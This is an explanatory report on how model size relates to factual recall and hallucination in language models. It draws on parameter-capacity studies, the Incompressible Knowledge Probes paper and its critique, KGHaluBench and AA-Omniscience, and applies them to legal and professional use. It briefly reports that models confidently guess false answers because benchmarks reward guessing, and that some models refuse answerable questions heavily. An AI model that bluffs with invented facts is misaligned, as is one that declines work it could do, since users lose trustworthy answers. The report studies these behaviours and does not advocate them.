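# Hallucination and model size: whether smaller AI models can be relied on for factual and professional work

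## What counts as a small model, and how its errors are counted

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text, such as a question or a contract to summarize, and writes text in reply. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each sell several models at very different prices. Among the latest models in Anthropic's *Models overview*, the most expensive, Claude Fable 5.2, costs $8 per million tokens of input (a token is a word or part of one). The cheapest, Claude Haiku 5.5, starts at $0.10, one eightieth as much. A law firm or clinic can get a fluent answer from either, but wants to know what it gives up by paying less, and above all whether the cheaper model makes things up more often.

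A model's price, its size and its rates of different kinds of error do not always change together. Many buyers would conflate them, guessing that a cheap model makes more errors because it is presumably a small one.

### Parameters

To write text, a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The computation runs through a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. During training, an algorithm adjusts those strengths, or weights, whenever the network makes mistakes. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, has a longer account for general readers. The adjustable numbers are called parameters, and a model's size is usually measured by counting them.

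Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, related size to factual knowledge using open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and count. These models ranged from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. No agreed line separates small from large. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) defines a small model practically, as one that fits on a common consumer device and responds fast enough to serve one user. In 2025 that included most models under 10 billion parameters, and the limit will presumably rise as devices improve.

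Many recent models have two sizes. In a mixture-of-experts model, parts of the network consist of many parallel sub-networks ("experts"), and a gating function sends each token to only a few of them. The total parameter count includes every stored parameter, while the active count includes only those used for a given token. Mixtral-8x7B, an example in *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), has 47 billion total parameters and about 13 billion active ones. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes an open-weight model with a wider gap. It has 31.75 billion total parameters, and each of its expert layers has 128 selectable experts, of which six are used per token, plus one shared expert that is always active. Its active count is 3.31 billion, or 3.75 billion including the table that turns input tokens into numbers, so it could fairly be advertised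 as a 3-billion or a 32-billion model. The active count largely determines the computing needed per token, but the total seems to matter more for remembering facts. Li found that the total predicted factual recall better than the active count did.

### How developers make a small model

The simplest way to make a small model is to train a network with fewer parameters from the start. Other methods start with a larger model. In distillation, the developer trains a small model to reproduce the larger one's outputs. Compression shrinks a finished model, either by pruning, which removes parts of the network, or by quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits.

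Nvidia combined several of these steps, according to *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025). It trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens of text, then shrank it to 9 billion parameters by removing whole layers and narrowing the rest, using distillation in the process. The smaller model can handle inputs of up to 128,000 tokens on a single graphics card with 22 GiB of memory.

Compression can lower a model's accuracy only slightly or make the model unusable, depending on the method. *Compression Technique Interactions in Small Language Models* (2026) covers 120 configurations of models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Storing each parameter in 8 bits saved 40–45% of memory and lowered accuracy by less than 0.5%. Combining one 4-bit format with one kind of pruning made the model unusable in all 16 combinations that the researchers tried, with output that looked fluent but was incoherent.

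Buyers of commercial small models seldom learn how the models were made. *The Future of Facts* (2026) classes Google's Gemini 3 Flash and 3.1 Flash Lite, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and nano, as distilled versions of larger models. It found a public report of 4-bit quantization for only one of the four, 3.1 Flash Lite.

### Price as a stand-in for size

Most commercial developers do not publish parameter counts. Buyers instead see a model's tier, its place in the developer's price range, which is an unreliable guide to size.

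Developers sometimes confirm the order of model sizes. The system card (a developer's safety and testing document) for OpenAI's *GPT-5* describes the nano version as smaller and faster than the mini, but gives no figures for the difference. A higher tier is not always a larger model, however. According to the same document, the "pro" setting is the ordinary thinking model run with more computation at answer time. Li found independent support for this. When GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro both answered a question about a rare fact wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 56% of the time, compared with a median of zero for models from different developers. Customers who pay for "pro" are therefore probably not getting a model that stores more facts.

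Prices also change for reasons unrelated to size. The comparison table for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists Claude Haiku 4.5 at $1 per million input tokens, ten times the starting price of its successor. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* page lists a price five times higher for prompts over 100,000 tokens, even though the model is the same.

Outsiders can estimate a hidden parameter count from price and speed, with an uncertainty of a factor of two or more. Li's method, which infers size from how many obscure facts a model gets right, is no more precise. Its margin is about a factor of three in either direction, so an estimate of 600 billion parameters is compatible with anything from about 190 billion to 1.9 trillion. It is reasonable to assume that a "mini" model is smaller than the full version from the same developer and generation, but comparing sizes across developers by price is little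 better than guessing.

### What counts as a hallucination

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". The research paper behind it, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates, all wrong. DeepSeek-V3 has about 600 billion parameters, so hallucination is not limited to small models.

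A network can learn spelling from regular patterns in the training text, but birthdays follow no pattern, so it has to memorize each one. Kalai and colleagues show that for such arbitrary facts, the hallucination rate after the first stage of training should be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, the model should give false answers to at least a fifth of birthday questions. Later training can lower the rate by teaching the model to abstain, which means declining to answer or saying that it does not know. But most tests give no credit for abstaining, while a guessed birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, so developers who tune their models for high test scores end up with models that guess.

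Some researchers don't count every false statement as a hallucination. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) count a statement as one only if it conflicts with the model's training data or with the text the model was given. If a model's training data ends in 2023 and a user asks in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics took place, the answer "Tokyo" is out of date but not a hallucination under this definition. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the choice of definition shapes what a benchmark measures, so it also affects the results. The narrower definition can help a developer find the cause of an error. But a lawyer who relies on an outdated statute has a problem under either definition, so in this report a hallucination is any false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact.

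Professionals run into at least three different failures that are called hallucination. One is a false answer from memory, such as a wrong birthday. The question has a right answer, but the model lacks it or fails to retrieve it.

Another kind of error is a claim that a supplied document does not support. Bang and colleagues give the example of a document which states that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars. If a model is asked where the games took place according to the document and replies "Paris", it has failed, even though Paris is true. Tasks that require the model to keep to a given text are called grounded tasks. They test reading more than recall, so a model with few stored facts is not obviously at a disadvantage.

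The remaining type of error is citing or describing a source or object that does not exist. Bang and colleagues asked models about Storyhouse, a made-up Hong Kong bookstore, and a typical bad reply praises its unique collections. However much a model knows, it cannot describe the shop correctly, so the only good response is to abstain or say that the shop does not seem to exist. Fabricated court cases and software packages are also errors of this type.

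Size need not affect all three alike. OpenAI argues that it may be easier for a small model to recognise its limits. For example, a model with no knowledge of Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, whereas a model with some knowledge has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. This argument is about what is possible, and whether small models on sale behave this way has to be measured.

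### Counting the errors

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on 6,000 closed-book questions, which a model must answer from memory without documents or search. Each model was told that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer. A separate grading model sorted the replies into four groups. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke, and the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it is accurate but not precise enough, and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that the model is not certain counts as an abstention. Let *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and abstaining replies.

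The table applies five measures to two invented models that are each asked 100 questions. The small model gets 20 right, 5 partly right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 45. The large one gets 60 right, 5 partly right and 25 wrong, and abstains on 10.

| Measure | Formula | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c / (c + p + i + a) | 20% | 60% |
| Overall error rate | i / (c + p + i + a) | 30% | 25% |
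| Hallucination rate | i / (p + i + a) | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Net score | 100 (c − i) / (c + p + i + a) | −10 | +35 |
| Share of attempted answers that are right | c / (c + p + i) | 36% | 67% |

The small model has a much lower hallucination rate than the large model but makes more false statements, 30 against 25. This is possible because the hallucination rate leaves out the questions a model answered correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer on the rest. The rest is 80 questions for the small model and 40, presumably harder, questions for the large one. The overall error rate equals the hallucination rate multiplied by the share of questions not answered correctly (for the small model, 0.375 × 0.80 = 0.30), so a model can lower it either by abstaining more or by getting more right. The ranking of real models also depends on the measure used. On the current version of the benchmark,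 Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, three different models lead on accuracy, hallucination rate and net score.

Two models in the same size tier can have nearly the same accuracy even though one gives about three times as many false answers. On SimpleQA, an earlier set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24% correctly and gpt-5-thinking-mini 22%. But o4-mini was wrong on 75% of the questions and abstained on 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. The two models count as the same tier because OpenAI lists gpt-5-thinking-mini as the successor to o4-mini.

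Authors use "hallucination rate" for different fractions. OpenAI divides wrong answers by all questions, which gives 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. Jackson and colleagues divide wrong answers by the questions the model did not answer correctly, which gives 33% for the same answers (26 out of 78). Bang and colleagues divide them by the questions it attempted, which gives 54% (26 out of 48). This report uses Jackson and colleagues' definition unless otherwise stated. None of these figures measures how often a model errs in ordinary office use, and those from AA-Omniscience are the least suited to that because its makers deliberately filtered the questions for difficulty.

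Net score comes closest to what a buyer cares about, but it assumes that one wrong answer cancels one right one. A model that abstained on every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models in the original test. Jackson and colleagues consider halving the penalty for wrong answers, but many professionals would want to raise it. If a wrong answer does *k* times as much harm as a right one does good, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds *k*/(1 + *k*), which is half when *k* is 1 and nine-tenths when *k* is 9. Scoring on accuracy alone sets *k* to zero, so any guess is worth making.

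In the invented example, the large model gives 60 right answers and 25 wrong ones, so it does more good than harm as long as *k*, the loss from an unnoticed wrong answer relative to the gain from a right one, stays below 2.4. For the small model, the limit is two-thirds. A firm with a higher *k* than that would do better with no model than with the small one, unless it can catch the errors.

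## Rare facts and storage capacity: the Incompressible Knowledge Probes study

A model has to guess a journal's founding year or a person's birthday unless it has memorized it. Parameters hold a limited amount of information, so a small model can store fewer such facts than a large one. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, the source of the previous section's estimates of model size, is mainly an attempt to measure the size of that difference.

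### How much a parameter can hold

Storage is measured in bits, and one bit stores the answer to one yes-or-no question. Li cites two estimates of how many bits of knowledge fit in a parameter. In 2025, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (a different Li) estimated about 2 bits, using synthetic facts that each consisted of an entity, an attribute and a value. Because the facts were made up, the experimenters knew exactly how much information there was to learn. The same year, Morris and colleagues estimated about 3.6 bits for GPT-type models, after separating what a model had memorized from the general patterns it had learned.

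At 2 bits each, 8 billion parameters hold at most 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes, and a trillion parameters hold at most 250 gigabytes. The higher estimate raises these limits to 3.6 and 450 gigabytes but leaves their ratio unchanged. Real models have less room for facts because the same parameters also store grammar, vocabulary and reasoning skills.

The year an institution was founded takes little space to store. A year between 1500 and 2025 is one of about 500 possibilities, which takes about 9 bits, though the model also has to link the year to the right institution. The difficulty is that there are so many facts to store. Lu and colleagues, cited by Li, estimate that memorizing all of Wikidata, a free public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. They also found that capacity grows in proportion to model size, so a model with 8 billion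 parameters would have room for less than 1% of Wikidata.

### Why common facts come first

During training, a fact affects a model's parameters each time it appears, whether that is twice or thousands of times. A few facts are extremely common on the web, and a vast number are rare (the "long tail"). In Li's account, each model retains facts that occur more often than a rough cutoff and loses the rest. Models with more parameters have a lower cutoff, so they retain rarer facts.

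Kandpal and colleagues documented the pattern in 2023. In the BLOOM family of models, accuracy on rare facts rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size, so each tenfold increase in size added about the same number of percentage points. The fit had an R² of 0.98, which means that size accounted for 98% of the variation in accuracy.

Facts about a famous subject can still be obscure. Thousands of texts name a well-known bridge, but few mention the year it opened. Among the most prominent Wikidata entries in the study, models got names right 73% of the time and founding years only 47%. For obscure entries, the figures were 30% and 26%. Founding years were harder than prominence would suggest for towns and easier for journals, perhaps because citations repeat journal names and dates so often. The models were also more prone to guess at years, giving wrong answers to 37–47% of questions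 about years and to fewer than 1% of questions about capitals. A model that recognizes a company may therefore still get the company's dates wrong.

### Seven tiers of obscurity

Li released the study in April 2026 and later revised it in response to criticism. Figures here come from the revision unless stated otherwise. The benchmark has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200, ranging from facts that almost every model can recall to facts that almost none can.

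GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions. About 82% of the questions it produced fell into the two easiest tiers, even when the prompt asked for harder ones, presumably because a model cannot write a reliable question about a fact it lacks. For the harder tiers, Li took 557 facts from Wikidata, many of them founding years, and the names of 345 computer scientists from publication databases. Models had to name each scientist's subfield and one real paper, system, institution or co-author. Naming only the subfield, which a model could guess, earned half a mark. Li added the other 97 questions by hand or from earlier versions.

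Each question's tier depended on which of six reference models answered it correctly. The models ranged from one with 0.5 billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose size is unpublished. For example, a question went into tier 3 if the 7.6-billion-parameter model missed it and the 32-billion one got it right. Questions that all six missed went into tier 7. Li discarded the roughly 15% of candidate questions that a smaller reference model got right and a larger one got wrong, on the grounds that such questions are usually ambiguous.

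Other filters removed questions whose answers a model could compute, as well as questions about researchers with very common names and researchers in machine learning, whose work is over-represented in training text. A later automated check removed another 89 ambiguous questions, leaving 1,311. A model's accuracy is the average of its seven tier scores. Wrong answers and refusals both count as zero.

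Choosing questions by whether larger models can answer them gives those models some advantage. This probably makes the relationship between size and accuracy look tidier than it is, but Li's filter doesn't seem to create the relationship. SimpleQA's short factual questions did not go through that filter, and size still accounted for 90% of the variation in scores across the ten open-weight models with published results.

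### What ten times fewer parameters cost

Across 93 open-weight models, Li found this relationship, with *N* standing for total parameters in billions:

accuracy (%) = 24.2 + 15.9 × log₁₀ *N*

The formula predicts 39% for a model with 8 billion parameters, 54% for one with 80 billion and 70% for one with 800 billion. R² is 0.910, but Li first excluded models that refused excessively or that later training had damaged. In a slightly larger set of 100 models, used for a different test, R² is 0.81.

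Individual models score above or below the line. The threefold margin on Li's size estimates corresponds to about 8 percentage points of accuracy in either direction. A tenfold difference in size will therefore usually show up in recall, but this variation can easily hide a threefold difference, which changes the predicted score by 7.6 points. DeepSeek V4 Flash, with 284 billion parameters, scored 75%, which the formula predicts for a model of about 1.5 trillion. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, with 300 billion, scored 54%, which the formula predicts for about 73 billion.

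Tiers also differ widely around the average of 15.9 points. The table gives the expected loss in each tier for a tenfold cut in size, along with the actual scores of two Meta models, one with nearly nine times as many parameters as the other.

| Tier | Example of a question | Points lost per tenfold cut | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capital of Norway | 7.2 | 99% | 97% |
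| 2 | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* | 14.4 | 99% | 96% |
| 3 | Founding year of Hunan Normal University | 27.5 | 81% | 51% |
| 4 | First year of the journal *Cancer* | 29.7 | 57% | 26% |
| 5 | Founding year of Eliot, a town in Maine | 22.4 | 22% | 3% |
| 6 | Founding year of Universitas Imelda Medan | 7.7 | 5% | 1% |
| 7 | Country where Tadekho Hill is located | 2.2 | 2% | 1% |

The losses in tiers 1 and 2 come mostly from very small models. A model with 8 billion parameters answers nearly all of those questions correctly, and in tiers 6 and 7 neither Llama model answers many correctly. The smaller one falls behind in the middle tiers, on facts that are documented but not widely repeated. This makes informal testing misleading, because people trying out a small model tend to ask questions whose answers they already know, and many of those are in the tiers where it does as well as a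 larger one.

Li did not test legal or medical facts, and the hardest tiers consist largely of questions about computer scientists and founding years. Questions about a landmark Supreme Court ruling would probably be easy and those about a minor appeal decision hard, but the study has no data on where the boundary lies.

### Total and active parameters

Total size predicted the accuracy of mixture-of-experts models with an R² of 0.67, and active size with an R² of 0.41. Benjamin and Lawrence (2026), in *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, re-ran the code of the April version and argue that this comparison exaggerates the gap, because most of the models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, which is too little variation for any measure to predict much. They found that typical prediction errors were only about 13% larger with active size than with total size. They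 still agree that total size is the better guide.

Google's Gemma 4 26B, which uses about 4 billion of its parameters per token, scored 45%. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, which uses all of its parameters for every token, scored 47%, and Gemma 3 4B scored 33%. So a model that is cheap to run because it uses few of its parameters at a time can score about as well on these questions as a conventional model of similar total size. A buyer who needs recall at low cost should check the total parameter count, where the developer publishes it.

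More reasoning at answer time helps less. Li compared 30 models with and without a "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Thinking mode raised accuracy by 2.3 points on average. The gain was largest in tiers 3 and 4 and vanished in tier 7, which fits the idea that reasoning can help a model find a stored fact but cannot supply a missing one.

### Small models improve at reasoning faster than at recall

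Small models have improved quickly at reasoning and other skills. In 2024, Xiao and colleagues proposed a "Densing Law", under which capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. At that rate, a new small model would match a model ten times its size from about a year earlier. If factual knowledge grew at the same rate, buyers could get the knowledge that small models lack by waiting for newer ones.

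Li tested this on 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, estimating how much accuracy changed per month at a fixed size. The Densing Law implies a gain of 1.29 points a month. The observed gain was 0.13 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33, so the true gain could well be zero. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science that relies heavily on reasoning, models of a given size gained about 2 points a month.

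Li attributes the contrast to the kind of information involved. A method for solving equations works for every equation, so better training can teach it to a model with fewer parameters. A founding year answers only one question and has to be stored separately.

The data do not rule out slow progress. The upper end of the interval is about 4 points a year, and without the six smallest models the estimate rises to 0.2 points a month, close to statistical significance (p = 0.06). Better training might also free some parameters for facts by storing skills more compactly. But 4 points a year is far below the 15 that the Densing Law implies. Benjamin and Lawrence repeated the test in several ways, for instance by allowing for differences between developers, and got the same result each time. They object only to Li's claim to have falsified the law, which was never meant to cover recall of facts.

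If last year's small model recalled too few facts for a firm's work, this year's will therefore probably not recall many more from memory, even if it writes and reasons far better. Letting the model look facts up is a more promising remedy, discussed in a later section.

### How much weight the study can bear

The study's only author, Li, is the chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI. In a comment on the critique by Benjamin and Lawrence, Li wrote that an AI agent and Anthropic's Claude Code had generated the paper, code, data and website in about four days, and that nobody had reviewed them before publication.

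The critics found two serious problems. In the April version, each wrong answer lost a point, so a model that guessed a lot could get a negative score in the harder tiers. According to Li's paper, such scores stayed negative, but the code raised them to zero, which inflated small models' scores. The critics also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of the questions about researchers. One question asked which country Cape Simpson is in, and the only accepted answer was Greenland, although there are other Cape Simpsons in Alaska and Antarctica.

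Correcting both problems cut the estimated size of GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion. Li accepted the criticism and conceded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revision drops the penalty for wrong answers and puts GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion, with a range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, but all of these estimates are too unreliable to use.

The link between size and knowledge is much more robust. Benjamin and Lawrence found a gain of about 15 points per tenfold increase in size in every reasonable subset they tried, including only small models, only large ones and only mixture-of-experts models. They estimated this from models with public parameter counts, so it does not depend on guesses about the size of closed models.

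Refusals also complicate the scores, because a model that declines to answer scores the same as one that hasn't stored the fact. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51%, well below the 73% of the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In tier 5, Sonnet 4 declined 85% of the questions, while 3.7 Sonnet declined 15% and got 77% right. Sonnet 4 may have stored many of the same facts, but its refusals make this impossible to tell.

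Refusals do not seem to explain the gap between larger and smaller models. Meta's Llama 3.1 models declined to answer many more of the hard questions than the Llama 3 models did, yet the gap between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions was 13 points in both generations.

### From missing facts to false answers

The revised scoring doesn't penalize wrong answers, so the headline accuracy measures knowledge, not hallucination. But an appendix to Li's revision gives enough information to calculate how errors change with size. If each wrong answer loses a point and negative scores are kept, a tenfold increase in size raises the score by 29.5 points instead of 15.9. The overall error rate therefore falls by the difference, 13.6 points.

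On average, an open-weight model one-tenth the size gives about 16 fewer right answers per 100 questions, about 14 more wrong answers, and only about two more abstentions. The split is approximate because some answers earned half marks, and the questions are much more obscure than those in ordinary office work. Still, the results suggest that when small models didn't know an answer, they usually gave a false one instead of abstaining.

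Individual models vary widely around this average. Mistral's Ministral 8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of parameters. In tier 5, Ministral answered 9% of the questions correctly and 88% wrongly, while Llama answered 3% correctly and 3% wrongly, and declined nearly all the rest. Their small size can explain why both got so few answers right, but not why Ministral answered almost every question when Llama declined most of them.

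### Recognizing the subject and getting the details right

Short questions are of little use for studying how errors appear in longer answers, such as a background note on a company or person. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on longer answers. Its software picks random subjects from Wikidata and asks for an overview of about 200 words that includes three particular facts. For the actor Robin Williams, these might be his occupation, place of birth and children. The instructions tell the model to say so if it does not know the subject well enough. Each model answered 150 questions in each of ten runs.

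The software first sets aside abstentions. It then compares each remaining answer with the subject's Wikipedia description to see whether the answer is about that subject. If it is, further programs check the three facts. The two checks produce separate error rates, and one changes much more with model size than the other.

The five models with 8 to 32 billion parameters failed the first check on 54.75% of attempted answers, compared with 11.91% for the large commercial models. The gap was much smaller for individual facts, with error rates of about 52% and 27%. An omitted fact counts as an error here, so these figures overstate how often the models said something false.

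Large commercial models differ from small open-weight ones in more than size, but the same pattern appears within the Llama 3.1 family. From the 8B model to the 405B model, failures to recognize the subject fell from 44% to 11%, and errors of detail fell from 52% to 27%. However, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, despite its size, failed to recognize the subject in 55% of its attempts, no better than the average small model.

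The check on the subject is fairly crude, since it only measures how similar two texts are. It agreed with human judges 78–79% of the time, compared with 88% for the check on facts. Errors of that size make the exact percentages doubtful, but they are unlikely to explain a drop from 55% to 12%.

A reader who knows anything about the subject can often spot an overview of the wrong person or company. But among the more capable models, about 40% of the checked answers had exactly one of the three facts wrong or missing. These answers look reliable, so a reviewer has to check every detail to find the problem. Larger models make fewer errors, but the ones that remain may therefore be harder to catch.

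Models with similar knowledge again differed in how often they declined to answer. Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B both wrote about the right subject on 38.8% of the questions. Llama declined 31% and wrote about the wrong subject on 30%, while Gemma declined fewer than 3% and wrote about the wrong subject on 59%.

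## Whether a model admits what it does not know: the AA-Omniscience benchmark

A model can give far more false answers than another with the same knowledge if it guesses where the other abstains. Li's questions and the 200-word overviews that Robertson and colleagues requested both showed this, but those tests mainly measured knowledge. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, measures both knowledge and abstention, using questions from professional fields.

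### How the test works

The first version, released in November 2025, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues chose fields where people already use language models and that together account for 44% of US wages.

A software agent running on GPT-5 took facts from official documentation and other well-regarded sources and turned them into the benchmark's questions, which have short, exact answers. It then rewrote or removed the ambiguous ones. "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many right answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case from 2020. It also deleted a question about the date of the last change to the Python 3.13 documentation, because answering it requires no knowledge of Python itself.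 Working from sources avoids the trouble Li had getting GPT-5 to produce hard questions.

The questions are meant for experts, and some would send even an expert to the files. One example in the grading instructions asks which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in *Loveless v. Diehl*, an Arkansas Supreme Court case from 1963. (It was Faulkner County.)

Models must answer the questions without consulting outside sources, and the prompt tells them to say when they do not know an answer. Few people add such an instruction in everyday use, so a model may guess more often in practice than in the test.

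Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the replies in the original test. Jackson and colleagues picked it because it agreed with human graders more closely than three other models did. Some of the grading rules it had to follow are debatable. Suppose a model is asked who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy. If it replies that it does not know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, the reply counts as an abstention, even though Ginet is the right answer. An answer of "1.5" counts as wrong if the correct software version is 1.5.0. The error counts therefore include some near misses that would do a programmer little harm.

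Each model takes the test once. Jackson and colleagues repeated the test ten times for a sample of models and found that the net scores hardly changed, so chance variation between runs explains very little of the difference between models.

### Larger models know more but do not reliably guess less

Only three of the 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones: Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. Opus 4.1 had the highest net score, at just 4.8.

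Among the open-weight models, accuracy clearly rose with parameter count, as in Li's study, but the hallucination rate did not consistently fall. Nemotron Nano 9B V2, which Nvidia had shrunk from 12 billion parameters to 9 billion, got a better net score than other models of similar or larger size. Llama Nemotron Super 49B v1.5 also did better than its size would suggest. Nvidia made both models, so its training methods may well have mattered more than their parameter counts.

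Large models show the same lack of pattern. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B beat larger versions of Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, because its hallucination rate of 51% was one of the lowest in the test. *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, June 2026) quotes newer scores from the same benchmark that show a wider gap. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, had a hallucination rate of 94%, while GLM-5.2, with less than half as many parameters, had a rate of 28%. The post uses these scores to argue against large models, but the hallucination rate leaves out every question a model gets right, so it doesn't show which of the two is more useful.

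A model's developer seems to predict its hallucination rate better than its size does. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 53% of the questions correctly, 14 points more than the previous leader. Its hallucination rate was 88%, the same as that of Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google had evidently added a lot of knowledge without changing how the model responded when it lacked an answer. Jackson and colleagues reported that Anthropic's models had the three lowest rates in the original test. Claude Haiku 4.5, from the company's cheapest tier, had a rate of 26%, and the more expensive Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 each had 48%.

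General ability is not a reliable guide either. MiniMax M2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did well on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, but had poor net scores on AA-Omniscience because they guessed so often. Net scores tended to rise with the cost of running a model, although Haiku 4.5 beat several much more expensive models.

Rankings also changed from one field to another. Opus 4.1 led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper version of Grok 4, came sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. An engineering firm that checked only the overall ranking could easily have missed it.

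### What the figures mean to a user

Haiku 4.5 answered 16% of the questions correctly. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, answered 39% correctly but had a hallucination rate of 81%, about three times Haiku's. Haiku looks far more reliable on hallucination rate alone.

Suppose a lawyer puts 100 such questions to each model. Haiku gets 16 right and answers 26% of the other 84 wrongly, or about 22 questions. GPT-5 gets 39 right and answers 81% of the other 61 wrongly, or about 49. Haiku leaves about 62 questions without a full answer, mostly because it declines them, and GPT-5 leaves about 12.

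The lawyer can use the hallucination rate to judge how often a model will give warning when it doesn't know an answer. When Haiku lacks the right answer, it gives a false one about a quarter of the time, while GPT-5 does so about four times out of five. The lawyer can estimate how many false statements will end up in the notes, if nobody checks them, from the overall error rate, which is 22% for Haiku and 49% for GPT-5.

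To judge how far to trust an answer that a model has given, the lawyer needs a third figure, the share of given answers that are right. Leaving aside the few partly correct ones, Haiku got 16 of 38 answers right (42%) and GPT-5 got 39 of 88 (44%). By declining more questions, Haiku gave less than half as many false answers as GPT-5, but the answers it did give were no more trustworthy.

The better choice therefore depends on whether the user checks the answers. A lawyer who checks every answer gets 39 confirmed facts from GPT-5 and only 16 from Haiku, but has more than twice as many answers to check with GPT-5. If one wrong answer cancels one right one, a lawyer who checks nothing is better off with Haiku, which has a net score of about −6, compared with about −10 for GPT-5. Because both scores are negative, that lawyer would do better still to use neither model on these questions.

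Caution is more useful when the model can look things up. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models like Haiku may suit work with search tools, because the model can search when it recognizes that it does not know something. But a model needs some knowledge to search well. In their example, a model asked about MCP (Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software) may search for "Multi Client Persistence" if it has never learned the abbreviation.

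### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues trace guessing to two stages of a model's development. In the first, the model learns to predict large amounts of text. To explain guessing at this stage, they compare writing true statements with recognizing them.

A model that cannot tell true statements about people's birthdays from false ones has no basis for preferring the true date when it writes one itself. Kalai and colleagues consider a test in which a model judges a list of statements, half of them true and half false. They prove that the model's rate of false statements after this stage must be at least about twice its error rate on the test, apart from corrections that are small when there are many more possible wrong answers than right ones. A model that misjudges 10% of a list of birthdays should therefore write false birthdays at least about 20% of the time.

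The proof assumes that the model is well calibrated, meaning that the probabilities it assigns match how often things occur in the text. Training on text prediction pushes models towards calibration. A model could avoid the errors by always answering that it does not know, but it would then predict ordinary text very badly, because people mostly state things when they write.

A model can fail the true-or-false test because the facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, or because its network is too simple to represent a pattern that does exist. A larger network can help in both cases, since it can memorize more facts and represent more complicated rules. The theory gives some reason to expect a small model to make more errors than a large one before anyone has taught either to abstain.

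Later training could turn many of those errors into abstentions, but most tests reward guessing. For example, if a model is 10% sure of its answer to each of 1,000 questions, it scores about 100 points more by guessing than by declining to answer them all.

Kalai and colleagues propose that test questions should state the penalty for errors. For example, a question could tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a wrong answer loses three points. AA-Omniscience deducts one point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%, but its prompt states only that abstaining is better than being wrong, not by how much. A model that answers when it is 40% sure will lose points on average, but it has not clearly violated the prompt.

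Artificial Analysis has since given developers a modest reason to care whether their models abstain. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the latest Intelligence Index score, and avoiding hallucination makes up another 5%.

### Do small models know their limits better?

OpenAI suggests that a small model may find it easier to recognize its limits, as with the model that knows no Māori. The results for Haiku 4.5 give this some support, since it was less accurate than Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.1 but guessed less often. However, gpt-oss-120b was about as accurate as Haiku and guessed far more, and the small open-weight models in Li's study mostly gave false answers when they did not know the right one. Limited knowledge may make it easier to train a model to abstain, but it is not enough to make the model abstain.

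A low hallucination rate is also weak evidence that a model recognizes its limits. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could write a program that never hallucinates. It would answer from a stored list or with a calculator, and reply "I don't know" to everything else.

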